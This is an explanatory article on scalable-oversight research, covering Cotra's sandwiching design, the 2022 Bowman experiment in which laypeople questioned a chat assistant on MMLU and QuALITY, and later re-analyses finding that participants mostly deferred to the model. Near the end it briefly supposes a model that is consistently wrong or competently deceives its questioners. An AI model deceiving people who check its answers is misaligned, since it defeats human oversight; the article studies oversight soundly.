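# How accurately non-experts answer expert-level questions with an AI model's help

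## What is measured, and against which baselines

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer many exam and research questions that most of their users could not. Since about 2022, researchers have run experiments to measure how much that ability helps users answer such questions themselves. Usually, people with no training in a field answer hard questions from it with a model to consult, and the researchers count the correct answers. The count is meaningful mainly in comparison with the scores of similar people working without the model, the model working alone, and specialists.

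People already ask chatbots medical and legal questions, so how accurately they answer with a model's help matters in practice. Many of these studies borrow their design from research on a second problem, how to supervise AI models. Developers train and check models partly by having people judge the output, which works as long as the judges can tell a good answer from a bad one but may fail on questions too hard for them. If people can get reliable answers from a model that knows more than they do and is sometimes wrong, they may be able to supervise it too. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) use "scalable oversight" to mean supervision that stays reliable after models reach and pass human ability.

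### Cotra's sandwich

The design comes from *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021), an essay by Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Its running example is health advice from GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. GPT-3 had been trained on a great deal of writing about symptoms and remedies, and could probably have advised a sick person better than strangers on Reddit would. But because it was trained to continue text, it tended to write like a random internet user. The problem is how people who know less medicine than the model can get its best advice, and how they can tell that they have.

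Cotra proposed to study the problem while somebody can still check the answers. Researchers pick a task at which a model's ability is sandwiched between that of a less capable group of people and a more capable one. Then they look for a procedure that lets the less capable group reproduce the judgments of the more capable one. For example, people who cannot program might try to get short working functions from a coding model. People who know little economics or physics might try to get good long answers in those fields, and people fluent only in English might try to get sound French translations, perhaps with a dictionary.

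In each of Cotra's examples, experts use their own demonstrations and feedback to train a reference model, which serves only as a baseline. Non-experts then try to match it by other means. In the discussion under the essay, Cotra agreed with a reader that experts and their data must stay entirely out of the non-experts' training process, and added that the essay should have stressed this more.

Bowman and colleagues' design involves non-expert participants, a model, and expert evaluators. The non-experts may not use any help from the experts, including anything the experts wrote beforehand. The experts take part only at the end of each round, when they judge how well the non-experts did. The rule exists because the method is meant for overseeing models that outperform every specialist, and a method that relied on expert knowledge would fail with such models.

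One reader of the essay doubted that this would work, noting that businesses have faced the same problem for centuries. An owner knows what a contract should achieve and a lawyer knows the law, but together they usually write a worse contract than an owner trained in law would. Cotra agreed that a solution might need new ideas, but replied that attempts at sandwiching could produce them.

In the full version of this experiment, non-experts keep training or steering a model until they are satisfied with it. Bowman and colleagues took two shortcuts in the first experiment of this kind. Their participants could only talk to a fixed model, and an answer key replaced the experts. These shortcuts make the experiment much easier to run, but it then tests how well people answer questions with a model's help instead of how well they train one. A multiple-choice exam also differs from the "fuzzy" tasks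 Cotra had in mind, such as giving advice, where no simple formula identifies good work. And an answer key can't show how much more an expert could have gotten from the same model.

### Four accuracies and three measures

Four quantities describe any such experiment. The values on the right are invented, to show the arithmetic.

| Quantity | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided accuracy (U) | Share of questions non-experts answer correctly without an AI model | 40% |
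| Model-alone accuracy (M) | Share the model answers correctly when it gets the question directly | 60% |
| Assisted accuracy (A) | Share non-experts answer correctly with the model's help | 65% |
| Expert accuracy (E) | Share specialists in the field answer correctly, measured or estimated | 90% |

Uplift is A − U, the gain over unaided non-experts, which is 25 percentage points here. The gain over the model alone is A − M, which is 5 points here and is negative when people with the model's help do worse than the model. The share of the gap between unaided non-experts and experts that assistance closes is (A − U) / (E − U), which is 25 / 50, or half, here.

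If the participants had copied the model's answers without reading the questions, they would have scored 60% and closed (60 − 40) / (90 − 40), or 40%, of the gap. They actually closed 50%, so their own judgment accounts for the other 10 percentage points.

Uplift and the gain over the model therefore matter for different purposes. Uplift matters to a patient deciding whether to ask a chatbot, and to anyone worried that novices could learn dangerous skills from one. The gain over the model matters more for supervision, since a supervisor who copies every answer catches no mistakes. An experiment can easily find a large uplift and a negative gain over the model. Uplift is also easier to test. One reader of Cotra's essay suggested that researchers who cannot run a full sandwiching experiment could instead test whether people supervise better with the tool than without it.

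### How the baselines move

Because people can guess correctly, multiple-choice scores overstate how much they know. Blind guessing is right 25% of the time on questions with four options and 50% of the time on questions with two. On four-option questions, someone who knows 20% of the answers and guesses the rest will score 40% on average, which is the 20% they know plus a quarter of the remaining 80%. With two options, the same person will average 60%. In general, the average score is c + (1 − c)k, where c is the chance rate and k is the share of answers the person knows.

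The number of answer options affects comparisons between studies. Experiments on debate, in which two AI models or people argue for opposing answers before a less informed judge, typically offer two options. Suppose that help raises k, the share of questions a person can answer without guessing, from 20% to 60%. With four options, the score rises from 40% to 70%, an uplift of 30 points. With two, it rises from 60% to 80%, an uplift of only 20 points, although the person has learned just as much. The share of the gap closed is the same in both formats, because the factor 1 − c, where c is the chance of guessing correctly, appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels. All this assumes blind guessing. Real people rule out silly options, which raises their scores above what the formula predicts, and fall for attractive wrong ones, which can pull their scores below chance.

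Model-alone accuracy depends heavily on the prompt. Bowman and colleagues tested one chat assistant on exam questions in several ways. It scored 57.2% when the prompt contained only the question and its four options, and 61.9% when five solved examples came first. In the most elaborate set-up, the assistant also wrote out its reasoning 20 times, a second model trained on human preferences picked the best attempt, and the assistant used that attempt to answer. It then scored 65.6%. The invented team from the table, which scored 65%, beats the model by almost 8 points under the first set-up and loses by 0.6 points under the last, so weak prompting makes the same team look better by comparison.

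There is a case for using the bare prompt as the baseline. Bowman and colleagues call a model capable of a task if modest effort makes it perform well, and misaligned if it is capable but still does badly when somebody simply asks. The participants' job is to draw out that unused ability, so it is natural to compare their results with the model's answer to the plain question. Bowman and colleagues also note that a baseline prompted with solved examples is artificially strong, because the examples include answers from an expert key. Both points are fair, but they don't support the claim that human judgment added something. To support that claim, a team has to beat the best automated method that works without a human, because a team that beats only the bare prompt may have done no more than prompt the model well.

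Better models' scores still depend on the settings used. The testing company Vals AI reports that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 67.4% on *GPQA Diamond*, a set of graduate science questions, without an extended reasoning phase and 75.3% with one. One version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse with the reasoning phase, scoring 81.6% without it and 76.5% with it. If an experimenter uses one setting for the baseline and another for the participants' assistant, the mismatch adds several points of error to the measured gain over the model.

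Unaided accuracy also varies, mostly with the resources that "unaided" participants may use. In the experiment by Bowman and colleagues, they had no web search, whereas GPQA, the question set behind the Vals AI table, gave its non-experts free use of the web. A person with a search engine is a tougher comparison than one without, so the same assistant can show a larger uplift in one study merely because that study banned browsing.

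### The question sets

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) dates from 2020 and has 15,908 four-option questions in 57 subjects, from nutrition to international law. Many come from practice tests for school, university and professional exams. The questions vary in difficulty, and an educated adult will know a fair number of the answers. Expert accuracy is usually given as 90%. Bowman and colleagues make clear that this is the score MMLU's creators hypothesised for a committee of specialists, not a result from testing experts. Any estimate of how much of the gap between non-experts and experts is closed on MMLU therefore depends on that guess.

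Frontier models now score very high on this kind of test. MMLU-Pro is a harder successor with ten options per question, which cuts the chance rate to 10%, yet Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 90.1% on it. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis has dropped MMLU-Pro from its main index because the test no longer separates the best models. According to the article, such scores may be high because test questions leaked into the models' training data. In a study with human participants, such a leak would raise M, and would also raise A for anyone who copies the model's answers.

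David Rein and seven colleagues designed GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A) in 2023 so that its answers would be harder to look up. Specialists wrote 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, other specialists validated them, and skilled non-experts then tried to answer them. Steel.dev, which keeps a leaderboard for the test, says such non-experts can't answer the questions even after 30 minutes or more on the open web. In one sample question, a chemist leaves the lab complaining that the compounds are "on top of each other", and the reader must choose what the chemist most likely means. An outsider may think of molecules sticking together, but chemists use the phrase for two substances that travel the same distance in chromatography, a method of separating mixtures. The right answer is that the compounds have similar polarities. A search engine is little help to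 someone who doesn't know that the remark is about chromatography.

According to the summary in LabIndex, a catalogue of AI benchmarks, the experts scored 65%, or 74% after discounting clear mistakes that they recognised in hindsight, and the non-experts scored 34% with unrestricted web access. Random guessing among four options would score 25% on average. If people guess at random whenever they don't know the answer, a score of 34% corresponds to knowing about one answer in eight. The choice of expert score also affects how much AI assistance appears to help. If assisted non-experts scored 50%, they would close 52% of the gap to experts using the 65% figure, but 40% using the 74% figure.

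Most published model scores come from GPQA Diamond, a 198-question subset of GPQA, and the human baselines quoted with it are often wrong. According to Vals AI, the subset includes only questions that the expert validators answered correctly and no more than one in three non-experts did. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* lists the commonly quoted accuracies of 65% for experts and 34% for non-experts beside these questions. The 34% can't be for the Diamond questions, because the selection rule caps non-expert accuracy at one third. LabIndex gives expert accuracy on Diamond as 81.3%, which is the figure to compare with current models' scores on the subset.

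Even that figure is too high, because the rule favours questions that the experts happened to get right. The rule also lowers the non-experts' scores, because it removes questions that several of them guessed correctly. If three people guess blindly at four-option questions, they will average 25%. On just the questions that at most one of them got right, they will average about 17%. The non-expert validators' results are therefore a poor estimate of U, and a study on GPQA Diamond has to test its own unaided participants.

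Models now score higher than both human groups on this set. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra first, at 96.3%. Vals AI no longer runs the test on new releases; the best result in its archive is 95.45%, or 189 of 198 questions.

Humanity's Last Exam, which the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI released in January 2025, was meant to remain difficult as models improved. Its 2,500 questions come from specialists across mathematics, the sciences and the humanities. The first models to take it tended to give wrong answers with high confidence. The exam is awkward to use in human studies because no one is a specialist in everything it covers, so E has to come from many people who each answer in their own field.

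QuALITY differs in that any fluent, college-educated reader can answer its multiple-choice questions after 15 to 30 minutes with the text, a short story of about 5,000 words. Careful readers without a time limit get 93.5% right. Bowman and colleagues made the task hard by allowing only five minutes. In other studies, including several on debate, the person answering never sees the story. A reader of Cotra's essay had proposed the same approach of taking people who could do a task and denying them the time or some of the facts.

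Hiding the story from the person is an easy way to create a real gap between person and model, but the gap is in information, not expertise. A person who doubts the model's account of the story can ask for the sentence that supports it and will understand that sentence, whereas a layperson who doubts a derivation in quantum mechanics can see every step and still not understand it. A good result on QuALITY is therefore weaker evidence about how well laypeople can answer expert questions with a model's help than a good result on GPQA would be.

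### When the model passes the experts

A question set suits a sandwiching experiment only if the model scores between the non-experts and the experts, so the right set depends on the model. In Vals AI's table, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 scored 30.6% on GPQA Diamond, not far above chance. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 53.8% and o1 scored 73.2%, both between the two human groups. Then o3 scored 84.1%, above the experts' 81.3%. The same questions went from too hard for the models to too easy within a handful of releases.

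Once M exceeds E, the measures become hard to interpret. If U is 40%, E is 80% and M is 96%, copying the model closes 140% of the gap between U and E. People who close exactly 100% of it, which would previously have counted as complete success, score 16 points below the model they consulted. Human judgment can also add very little. A model at 96.3% misses about 7 of the 198 Diamond questions, so to beat it a participant must correct more of those 7 answers than they spoil among the other 191. Such a study mostly measures whether people accept the model's answers, which is useful to know about patients using chatbots but reveals little about how well people can supervise a model.

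The remaining 7 misses may not be the model's errors. LabIndex cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that about 8% of the questions, or about 16 of the 198, may be invalid. If the estimate is right, a model with only 7 misses matched the answer key on at least 9 invalid questions, possibly because the answers had leaked. The estimate could also be too high. Either way, differences of a point or two at the top of this scale are not meaningful.

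Researchers can restore the sandwich, with the model between non-experts and experts, by going back to a weaker model, but they would then be studying an assistant that few people still use. They can also look for harder questions. In November 2026 the nine tests in Artificial Analysis's main index included HLE-Diamond, a refined version of Humanity's Last Exam, but not GPQA. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) argues that short, text-only, easily graded questions on which experts still beat the models are running out. It recommends giving up at least one of those properties, for instance by using pictures or much longer tasks. Pictures may not help here, because a model that does worse than the non-experts does not fit in the sandwich either. In Epoch AI's own example, the best models scored around 40% at matching furniture parts to the steps of an assembly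 manual, which ordinary people can do in under half an hour.

Cotra anticipated that models would eventually be better than every human at some fuzzy task, such as stock-picking, and suggested comparisons for that case. One was to give fund analysts and members of the public the same assistance and compare their results. If the method works, the two groups should do about equally well despite the analysts' training. Another was to compare a model trained on human judgments with one trained on actual share prices over the following year.

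Cotra also expected that methods that work when a model's ability lies between that of non-experts and experts would have a good chance of working when models surpass the experts, provided the tools contained none of the experts' knowledge and had worked in several fields and for people of several levels of ability. The 2022 experiment, with ten participants and two question sets, was a first step towards meeting these conditions.

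## Free conversation with a model: the 2022 experiment and its re-analysis

Bowman and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, published their experiment in November 2022. Participants could use the chat assistant however they liked, and they scored well above both their own unaided level and the assistant's. Three years later, other researchers re-analyzed the transcripts and found that a much simpler habit than careful questioning could explain part of that success.

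### Ten participants and two tests

The assistant was a language model with 52 billion parameters that Anthropic had trained on human ratings to be helpful in conversation. The data-labelling company Surge AI recruited ten people and split them into two groups of five. One group answered exam questions from MMLU with no time limit, and the other had five minutes for each QuALITY question.

Each participant answered 100 questions with the assistant and then a different 100 without any help. Surge paid them at least $20 an hour, with no bonus for correct answers.

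On QuALITY, the software put the whole story into the chat before the participant arrived. On MMLU, the chat began empty, and participants decided what to type or paste. A reset button cleared the conversation from the assistant's memory but left it on the participant's screen. Resetting was useful because the assistant rarely contradicted itself, so an early mistake tended to affect the rest of the conversation. The instructions warned that simply asking for the answer would work less than three quarters of the time, and set a target of 80 or 90%.

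Participants picked one of five confidence levels with each answer, and the software then revealed the correct option. People who supervise a model on an open question don't get this feedback, but Bowman and colleagues allowed it so that participants could find out which approaches worked. They saw little sign of learning, as accuracy rose by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves of the assisted questions. But this comparison would miss early learning, because someone who discovers within ten questions that the assistant is bad at arithmetic will benefit in both halves.

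The published results exclude one of the five participants on each test. The person excluded from MMLU scored 84% unaided, while the other four averaged 57%, and the person excluded from QuALITY scored 89%, while the other four averaged 49%. Both did better alone than the model ever did. The researchers could not fully rule out cheating, but thought it more likely that the first was very good at trivia and the second at speed-reading. Excluding them makes sense in a test of sandwiching, which requires a model that outperforms unaided non-experts, but it lowers the baseline. With them, unaided accuracy would have been 62.6% on MMLU and 56.7% on QuALITY. They were also the participants most likely to have done no better, or worse, with the assistant.

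### The scores

| | MMLU accuracy | MMLU calibration error | QuALITY accuracy | QuALITY calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided individuals, no web search (U) | 57.2% | 6 | 48.6% | 17 |
| Unaided, weighted majority vote | 66.0% | 10 | 50.0% | 15 |
| Model, bare question | 57.2% | 6 | 59.2% | 7 |
| Model, five solved examples | 61.9% | 4 | – | – |
| Model, best of 20 attempts (M) | 65.6% | 16 | 66.9% | 17 |
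| Assisted individuals (A) | 75.4% | 12 | 76.8% | 7 |
| Assisted, weighted majority vote | 78.0% | 18 | 86.0% | 11 |
| Experts, or untimed readers for QuALITY (E) | 90.0% | – | 93.5% | – |

The assistant raised individual participants' scores by 18.2 points on MMLU and 28.2 on QuALITY. Participants using it also outscored the best automated method of getting answers from the model, by 9.8 points on MMLU and 9.9 on QuALITY. All eight participants scored above 71% with the assistant.

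On MMLU, assistance closed 18.2 of the 32.8 points between unaided people and experts, or about 55% of the gap. On QuALITY, it closed 28.2 of 44.9 points, or about 63%. Copying the best-prompted model would have closed about 26% of the gap on MMLU and 41% on QuALITY. So on MMLU, the answers that the researchers could get from the model automatically account for less than half of the improvement.

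The samples are small. Four people answering the same 100 questions give 400 answers, but a hard question is hard for all four, so the answers carry less information than 400 separate ones would. In the worst case they carry only as much as 100 separate answers, which makes the standard error of an assisted score a little over 4 points. The gain over the model on MMLU could then plausibly be anything from about 1 to 19 points. Assisted people probably did beat the model, but the 10-point figure is too imprecise to rely on.

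The hypothesised expert score on MMLU is even less certain. In *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) estimated it at 89.8%. They used the 95th-percentile scores of real exam candidates where they could, such as around 87% for the US medical licensing exams, and made an "educated guess" elsewhere. If the true figure were 85%, the participants would have closed 65% of the gap, and if it were 95%, only 48%.

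Hendrycks and colleagues had already tested non-experts on MMLU, although Bowman's team believed it was the first to put the questions to people. Hendrycks's participants, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, scored 34.5%. After correcting for blind guessing, that means they knew about 13% of the answers. The four Surge participants scored 57.2%, which means they knew about 43%. They were non-experts in the sense that no one is an expert in all 57 MMLU subjects, but they already knew a good deal, which helps explain the result.

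The top score for QuALITY was measured, but on groups. *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021) took the majority answer of three new readers on each of 367 questions. The fairest comparison is therefore with the groups in the experiment. Voting together, assisted participants scored 86.0% and unaided ones 50.0%, so assistance closed 83% of the gap between the unaided score and the top score.

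### Confidence

Access to the assistant raised participants' average confidence from 54% to 80% on MMLU and from 38% to 75% on QuALITY. Calibration improved on QuALITY, where unaided participants were underconfident by about 11 points and assisted participants' confidence almost exactly matched their accuracy. On MMLU, participants went from slightly underconfident to about 5 points overconfident.

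The calibration errors in the table measure the same thing in more detail. The researchers grouped answers by stated confidence, compared each confidence level with the share of its answers that were correct, and averaged the differences. For example, if 39% of answers given with 42% confidence are correct, the error at that level is 3 percentage points. With the model's help, the average error rose from 6 to 12 points on MMLU but fell from 17 to 7 on QuALITY.

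Combining several people's answers made overconfidence worse. The weighted vote assigns each participant's stated confidence to the option they chose and splits the remainder evenly among the other three. It then multiplies each option's probabilities across the four participants and picks the option with the highest product. The group reached the maximum confidence of 99% on 84 of the 100 MMLU questions, but was wrong on about 16 of those 84. On QuALITY, it was wrong on about 11 of the 89 questions where it was that confident.

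Multiplying probabilities assumes that people make their mistakes independently. If four people each choose the same option with 80% confidence, the product leaves well under 0.1% for the other options combined. But these four had all consulted the same assistant, so one plausible falsehood from it could mislead them all.

### How people questioned the assistant

For each question, MMLU participants exchanged about 11 messages with the assistant, counting both sides, and reset the chat twice. They came to trust it on facts but not on long chains of reasoning, especially arithmetic. Many asked for definitions and single facts before asking about the question itself. One explained that this avoided "get[ting] primed into believing false answers". Bowman and colleagues point out that earlier research on human–AI teams had similarly found that people do worse when they see the machine's answer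 before trying the problem.

Another technique was to turn each option into a true-or-false statement and reset the chat after each one, so that the assistant's verdict on one option could not affect its verdict on the next. If it judged two incompatible statements true, the participant knew that at least one verdict was wrong. Participants also asked the assistant to work through questions step by step, and corrected errors when they saw them. The assistant readily accepted corrections, which helped when the participant was right but did harm when the participant had misunderstood.

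In one of the randomly sampled dialogues that the researchers published, a participant used the assistant to answer a law question. A farmer sells land on condition that later buyers build only single-family houses on lots of at least two acres, and the participant had to name this kind of condition. The participant first described the case without giving the four options, and the assistant called the condition a restrictive covenant, which was not one of them. The participant then reset the chat and asked what each option meant and which one a limit on lot size would be. The assistant chose a negative covenant. After another reset, the participant pasted in the whole case with all four options, got the same answer, and correctly chose it.

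The same care could still lead to a wrong answer, as in a dialogue that the researchers picked out as a warning. The participant had to say which leadership style got the most work out of the subjects in a 1939 experiment by the psychologist Kurt Lewin and two colleagues. The answer key gives authoritarian leadership. The participant asked for background, reset the conversation, and tested two options as true-or-false statements. The assistant rejected both, including the correct one, and the participant chose democratic leadership.

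The participant could have noticed that the model's replies contradicted each other. In one, hands-off leadership had produced the least work, and in the next, authoritarian leadership was the least effective. The participant either missed the contradiction or did not know how to interpret it. A layperson can do little more than check a model's answers for consistency, which can show that the model is unreliable on some point without showing which statement is false.

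Participants used different tactics on QuALITY. Under time pressure, they asked the assistant for quotations and searched the story for them, or searched for distinctive words in its paraphrase, such as "radium gun". They found the assistant more reliable about a story's events than about its meaning.

In one of the sampled dialogues, the participant had to say what a space patrolman called Dennis had lost by spending a night in a pleasure palace. The assistant answered that the night had let a pirate escape, and supported this with an excerpt that did not mention the escape. The participant then asked about details in the options, including whether Dennis got mugged, had a girlfriend or went into rehab. The assistant dodged the question about the mugging, but its other replies were enough to pick the right option. The participant never showed the assistant the options or asked it to choose.

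### Six reservations

Bowman and colleagues did not think plain conversation would be good enough for supervising more capable models. One of their six reasons was that the experiment relied on two shortcuts, a fixed model and an answer key. Because the answers were revealed, participants did not have to make the difficult judgment of when a method had become reliable. Excluding the two best unaided performers introduced a selection effect. Participants were also sometimes confidently wrong, which rules the method out where the stakes are high.

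The other two reasons concern the model. Questioning a model draws out only the knowledge that appears in its answers, and other incentives or an examination of its internal workings might draw out more. The assistant's training data also included many multiple-choice questions, whereas supervision matters most on tasks unlike anything in training.

Some of these problems make the result look better than it should. The revealed answers can only have raised assisted accuracy, and the exclusions enlarged the uplift. Untapped knowledge has the opposite effect, since people could have done better still. A more basic doubt, separate from all six problems, is whether participants beat the model by judging its answers at all.

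### Back to the transcripts

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) re-analysed the original conversations. Bowman's team also gave them data from a replication with a stronger model. Recchia and colleagues counted the messages participants sent on each question, because longer conversations might end in correct answers more often if participants had gained mainly by cross-examining the assistant.

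| Average messages sent | When the answer was correct | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, original | 4.52 | 5.60 |
| MMLU, replication | 3.61 | 5.80 |
| QuALITY, original | 4.53 | 4.54 |
| QuALITY, replication | 4.35 | 4.59 |

On MMLU, participants in both datasets were right more often after shorter conversations. Those who sent more than one message were right less often than those who sent one or none, and those who reset the chat were right less often than those who never did. In the original data, each extra message was associated with 7% lower odds of a correct answer, equivalent to a drop from a 75% chance of being right to about 74%. In the replication, the odds were 15% lower per message. On QuALITY, conversation length made no detectable difference to accuracy.

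The original MMLU result is not strong evidence on its own. If length and accuracy were unrelated, a gap that large would arise by chance about once in 80 times, and that calculation treats 399 answers from four people as independent. In the replication, the gap was twice as large and would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times, so the pattern is probably real.

The conference version of *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) adds that accuracy on MMLU was highest when participants sent no messages. These participants knew the answer and never consulted the assistant. The finding suggested a strategy called selective deference, in which people answer for themselves when they know the answer and otherwise copy the model. A person and a model working this way can be more accurate together than either alone, even though the person never catches the model in a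 mistake.

Selective deference could not have worked on QuALITY, because hardly anyone knows the answer to a question about a story they have not read. Recchia and colleagues think this is why the two tests differ. The sampled dialogues suggest that participants outperformed the model on QuALITY because the assistant, which had the text, was good at finding things in it, while they were better at working out which option the findings supported. This is much closer to real supervision than selective deference is, though on a test where laypeople can check the evidence.

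### Selective deference in numbers

An example with invented figures shows how much this strategy can achieve. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40% of a set of four-option questions and guesses at random on the rest. The model correctly answers 78% of the questions the person knows, which tend to be easier, and 58% of the others.

- Unaided, the person scores 40% + (60% × 0.25) = 55%.
- The model alone scores (40% × 0.78) + (60% × 0.58) = 66%.
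- Together, by selective deference, they score 40% + (60% × 0.58) = 74.8%.

The real MMLU scores were 57.2%, 65.6% and 75.4%. The invented person comes within about two points of each, even though they never read the model's explanations.

As before, k is the share of answers the person knows and c is the chance rate. Let m₁ be the model's accuracy on the questions the person knows and m₂ its accuracy on the rest. The uplift is (1 − k)(m₂ − c) = 0.6 × 0.33, or 19.8 points, all from questions the person did not know. The gain over the model is k(1 − m₁) = 0.4 × 0.22, or 8.8 points, all from questions the person knew and the model would have gotten wrong.

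The values of 78% and 58% were chosen to produce the close match, so the match is not evidence that participants behaved this way. But selective deference can fit the real scores without implausible values. If participants knew 43% of the answers, as their unaided score implies, the model has to answer about 77% of those questions and 57% of the rest correctly. A model would be expected to do better on questions that laypeople can answer. If it had been equally accurate on both kinds, the strategy would have raised participants' scores to about 80%, which is more than they achieved.

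The strategy depends on people recognizing which questions they can answer correctly. If the hypothetical person is right on only 90% of the questions that feel familiar, the assisted score drops to 70.8%, and the gain over the model shrinks from 8.8 points to 4.8. At 78% the gain disappears, because the model would have done equally well on those questions. The MMLU participants were well placed to use this strategy, since their calibration error when working alone was only 6.

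Selective deference becomes less useful for supervision as models improve. If the same person works with a model that gets 96% of the familiar questions and 90% of the others right, the model alone scores 92.4% and the pair 94%. The uplift doubles to 39 points, which is very good for the user, but the gain over the model alone falls to 1.6 points. The model's errors on questions the person does not know still go uncorrected. More recently, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that people were right and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini was wrong on only 8.9% of questions, and that assisted people gained mainly by adopting correct suggestions.

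### What the transcripts leave open

Long conversations could help participants and still be linked to wrong answers, because harder questions may prompt people to ask more. For example, a participant might find half the questions easy, send one message on each and get 90% of them right. On each hard question, the same person might send eight messages, which raises accuracy on that half from 45% to 60%. The longer conversations would then go with more wrong answers, even though they raised the overall score from 67.5% to 75%. Counting messages is not enough to tell this participant from one who copies the assistant whenever in doubt.

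The average length of the conversations is evidence against the simplest version of the theory, that participants either answer alone or copy the assistant. Doing either takes no more than one message, yet participants in the original experiment sent four or five before a typical correct answer, so they were plainly doing more. Whether the extra messages made a difference is less clear, because a person can ask for definitions, reset the chat twice and still choose whatever the assistant picks. In the land-sale dialogue, the participant chose the answer that the assistant gave when it finally saw the full question. The same happened in the only other MMLU dialogue in the random sample, about the sociologist Max Weber.

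The voting results also hint that people mostly deferred to the assistant when in doubt on MMLU and mostly reasoned for themselves on QuALITY. Pooling answers helps when people make different mistakes. On MMLU, voting added 8.8 points for unaided participants but only 2.6 for assisted ones, as would happen if the assistant had led them all to the same mistakes. On QuALITY, it added 1.4 points for unaided participants and 9.2 for assisted ones. These differences are rough because each condition had only 100 questions.

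The 2022 data can't show how much of the gain came from questions that participants could already answer, because they answered one set of questions with the assistant and a different set without it. Recchia and colleagues ran a new experiment that asked for people's own answers first and used questions that almost none of them could answer, so that they had little knowledge to fall back on. The assisted participants scored below the model.

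## Law, medicine and Lojban: tests where people start near chance

Recchia and colleagues needed fields that few participants would know, to leave little room for selective deference. They tried GPT-3.5 on several and kept four in which it was right about 75% of the time: contract law, the law of evidence, medicine, and Lojban, an invented language like Esperanto. At that accuracy, the model's answers are worth copying, but about a quarter of them still need correcting.

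The legal questions came from a book of practice questions for the American bar exam, and the medical ones from a surgery textbook. The researchers kept only the right answer and one wrong answer to each question, so blind guessing would score 50%. They preregistered both of their experiments, publishing their hypotheses and planned analyses in advance.

One question from the second experiment asked for the better Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." The two options differed only in one word, *klaku* or *krixa*. Participants first estimated how likely each option was to be correct. They then read an answer from GPT-4 that went through the sentence phrase by phrase, translated *klaku* as "cry" and *krixa* as "scream", and chose the option with *klaku*.

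To check this, a participant had to look up two words in a language they had probably never seen. One screen recording shows a participant searching Google for the words and finding a Lojban dictionary. Its entry for *krixa* gives crying out, yelling and howling, which supports GPT-4's answer, but it also calls the person doing it "a crier", which could lead a beginner to the opposite conclusion. This is still one of the easier answers to check. Someone checking an answer about hearsay has to find the rule and its exceptions, then decide which applies to the facts.

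### Questioning the model

In the first experiment, 192 people from Prolific, a website that supplies research participants, each answered four questions, one per field. The Lojban question here was simpler and asked which of two strings of words was a grammatical sentence. Participants gave their own answer, questioned the model for as long as they liked without web search, and answered again. The instructions included tactics that had seemed to work in 2022, such as asking for single facts first and resetting the chat. The typical participant spent about seven minutes on each question.

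According to the conference version of the paper by Recchia and colleagues, participants in this experiment talked to the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, and only the second experiment used GPT-4. The preprint names GPT-4 in its introduction to this experiment but GPT-3.5 in its methods.

| | Conversation with GPT-3.5 | Web research after reading GPT-4's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided, no web search (U) | 55% | – |
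| Unaided, web search allowed (U) | – | 73% (10 people) |
| Model alone (M) | 75% | 75% |
| Assisted, no extra material (A) | 69% | 74% |
| Assisted, with arguments for both options (A) | 73% | – |
| Assisted, with AI-written research guidance (A) | – | 73% |

Across both groups in the conversation experiment, accuracy rose 16 points, from 55% to 71%, but remained 4 points below that of the model's direct answers (p = .007). After correcting for guessing, a score of 55% on two-option questions means that people knew about 10% of the answers. With perfect selective deference, they would have answered those questions themselves and copied the model on the rest, scoring about 77.5% (the 10% they knew plus 75% of the remaining 90%). This strategy could therefore have beaten the model by only about 2.5 points.

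Each participant was given exactly one question that the model had answered wrongly when the researchers asked it directly. Participants answered 72 of these 192 questions correctly. The model had answered the other 576 questions correctly when asked directly, and the participants' overall score of 71% implies that they got about 103 of those wrong. They therefore introduced more errors than they corrected.

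Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations to find out how participants had reached the right answer. In 20 of them, the model's replies happened to support the right answer, so a participant could succeed by believing it. In another 12, success had little to do with questioning the model. Four people had apparently chosen the opposite of what they intended, one had broken the rules by using an outside source, one already knew the answer, and six had learned nothing useful. In the remaining 40, participants caught the model contradicting itself, which usually made them distrust its answer, or worked out the right answer by probing the model in different ways, or did both.

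Those 40 cases, about a fifth of the 192 opportunities, are the experiment's best evidence that laypeople can catch a model's mistakes. But they depend on the model contradicting itself. A model that was consistent in its errors, or that deceived people competently, would give a questioner much less evidence of its mistakes.

The 20 cases in which the model changed its answer also make the comparison with 75% less exact, because that figure describes the model's replies to one prompt before the experiment. If the model sometimes switched from wrong to right in conversation, it probably sometimes switched from right to wrong too, which may explain some of the 103 lost answers.

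### Arguments for both answers

Half the participants began each conversation by reading two arguments the model had written, one for each option. The arguments were meant to reduce confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favor evidence that supports what one already believes. This group scored 73%, not significantly different from the model's score (p = .37), while those who saw no arguments scored 69%, significantly below it (p = .003). But in the planned test, the two groups did not differ significantly in how much their accuracy improved.

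The arguments did seem to help when the model's direct answer was wrong. On those questions, people who had read the arguments were more accurate (p < .001). Only one question in four was of this kind, so a gain of 16 points on them would add just 4 points to the overall score, which is easy to miss. People who read both arguments also moved less towards the model's answer. On average, someone who began 50% confident in that answer would have ended at about 74% after reading the arguments and 83% without them.

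The accuracy result was not among the planned analyses. A related test that was planned found no evidence that the arguments helped people move towards the model more selectively. People who read the arguments also gave less accurate probabilities overall, probably because they became less confident in a model that is right three times in four.

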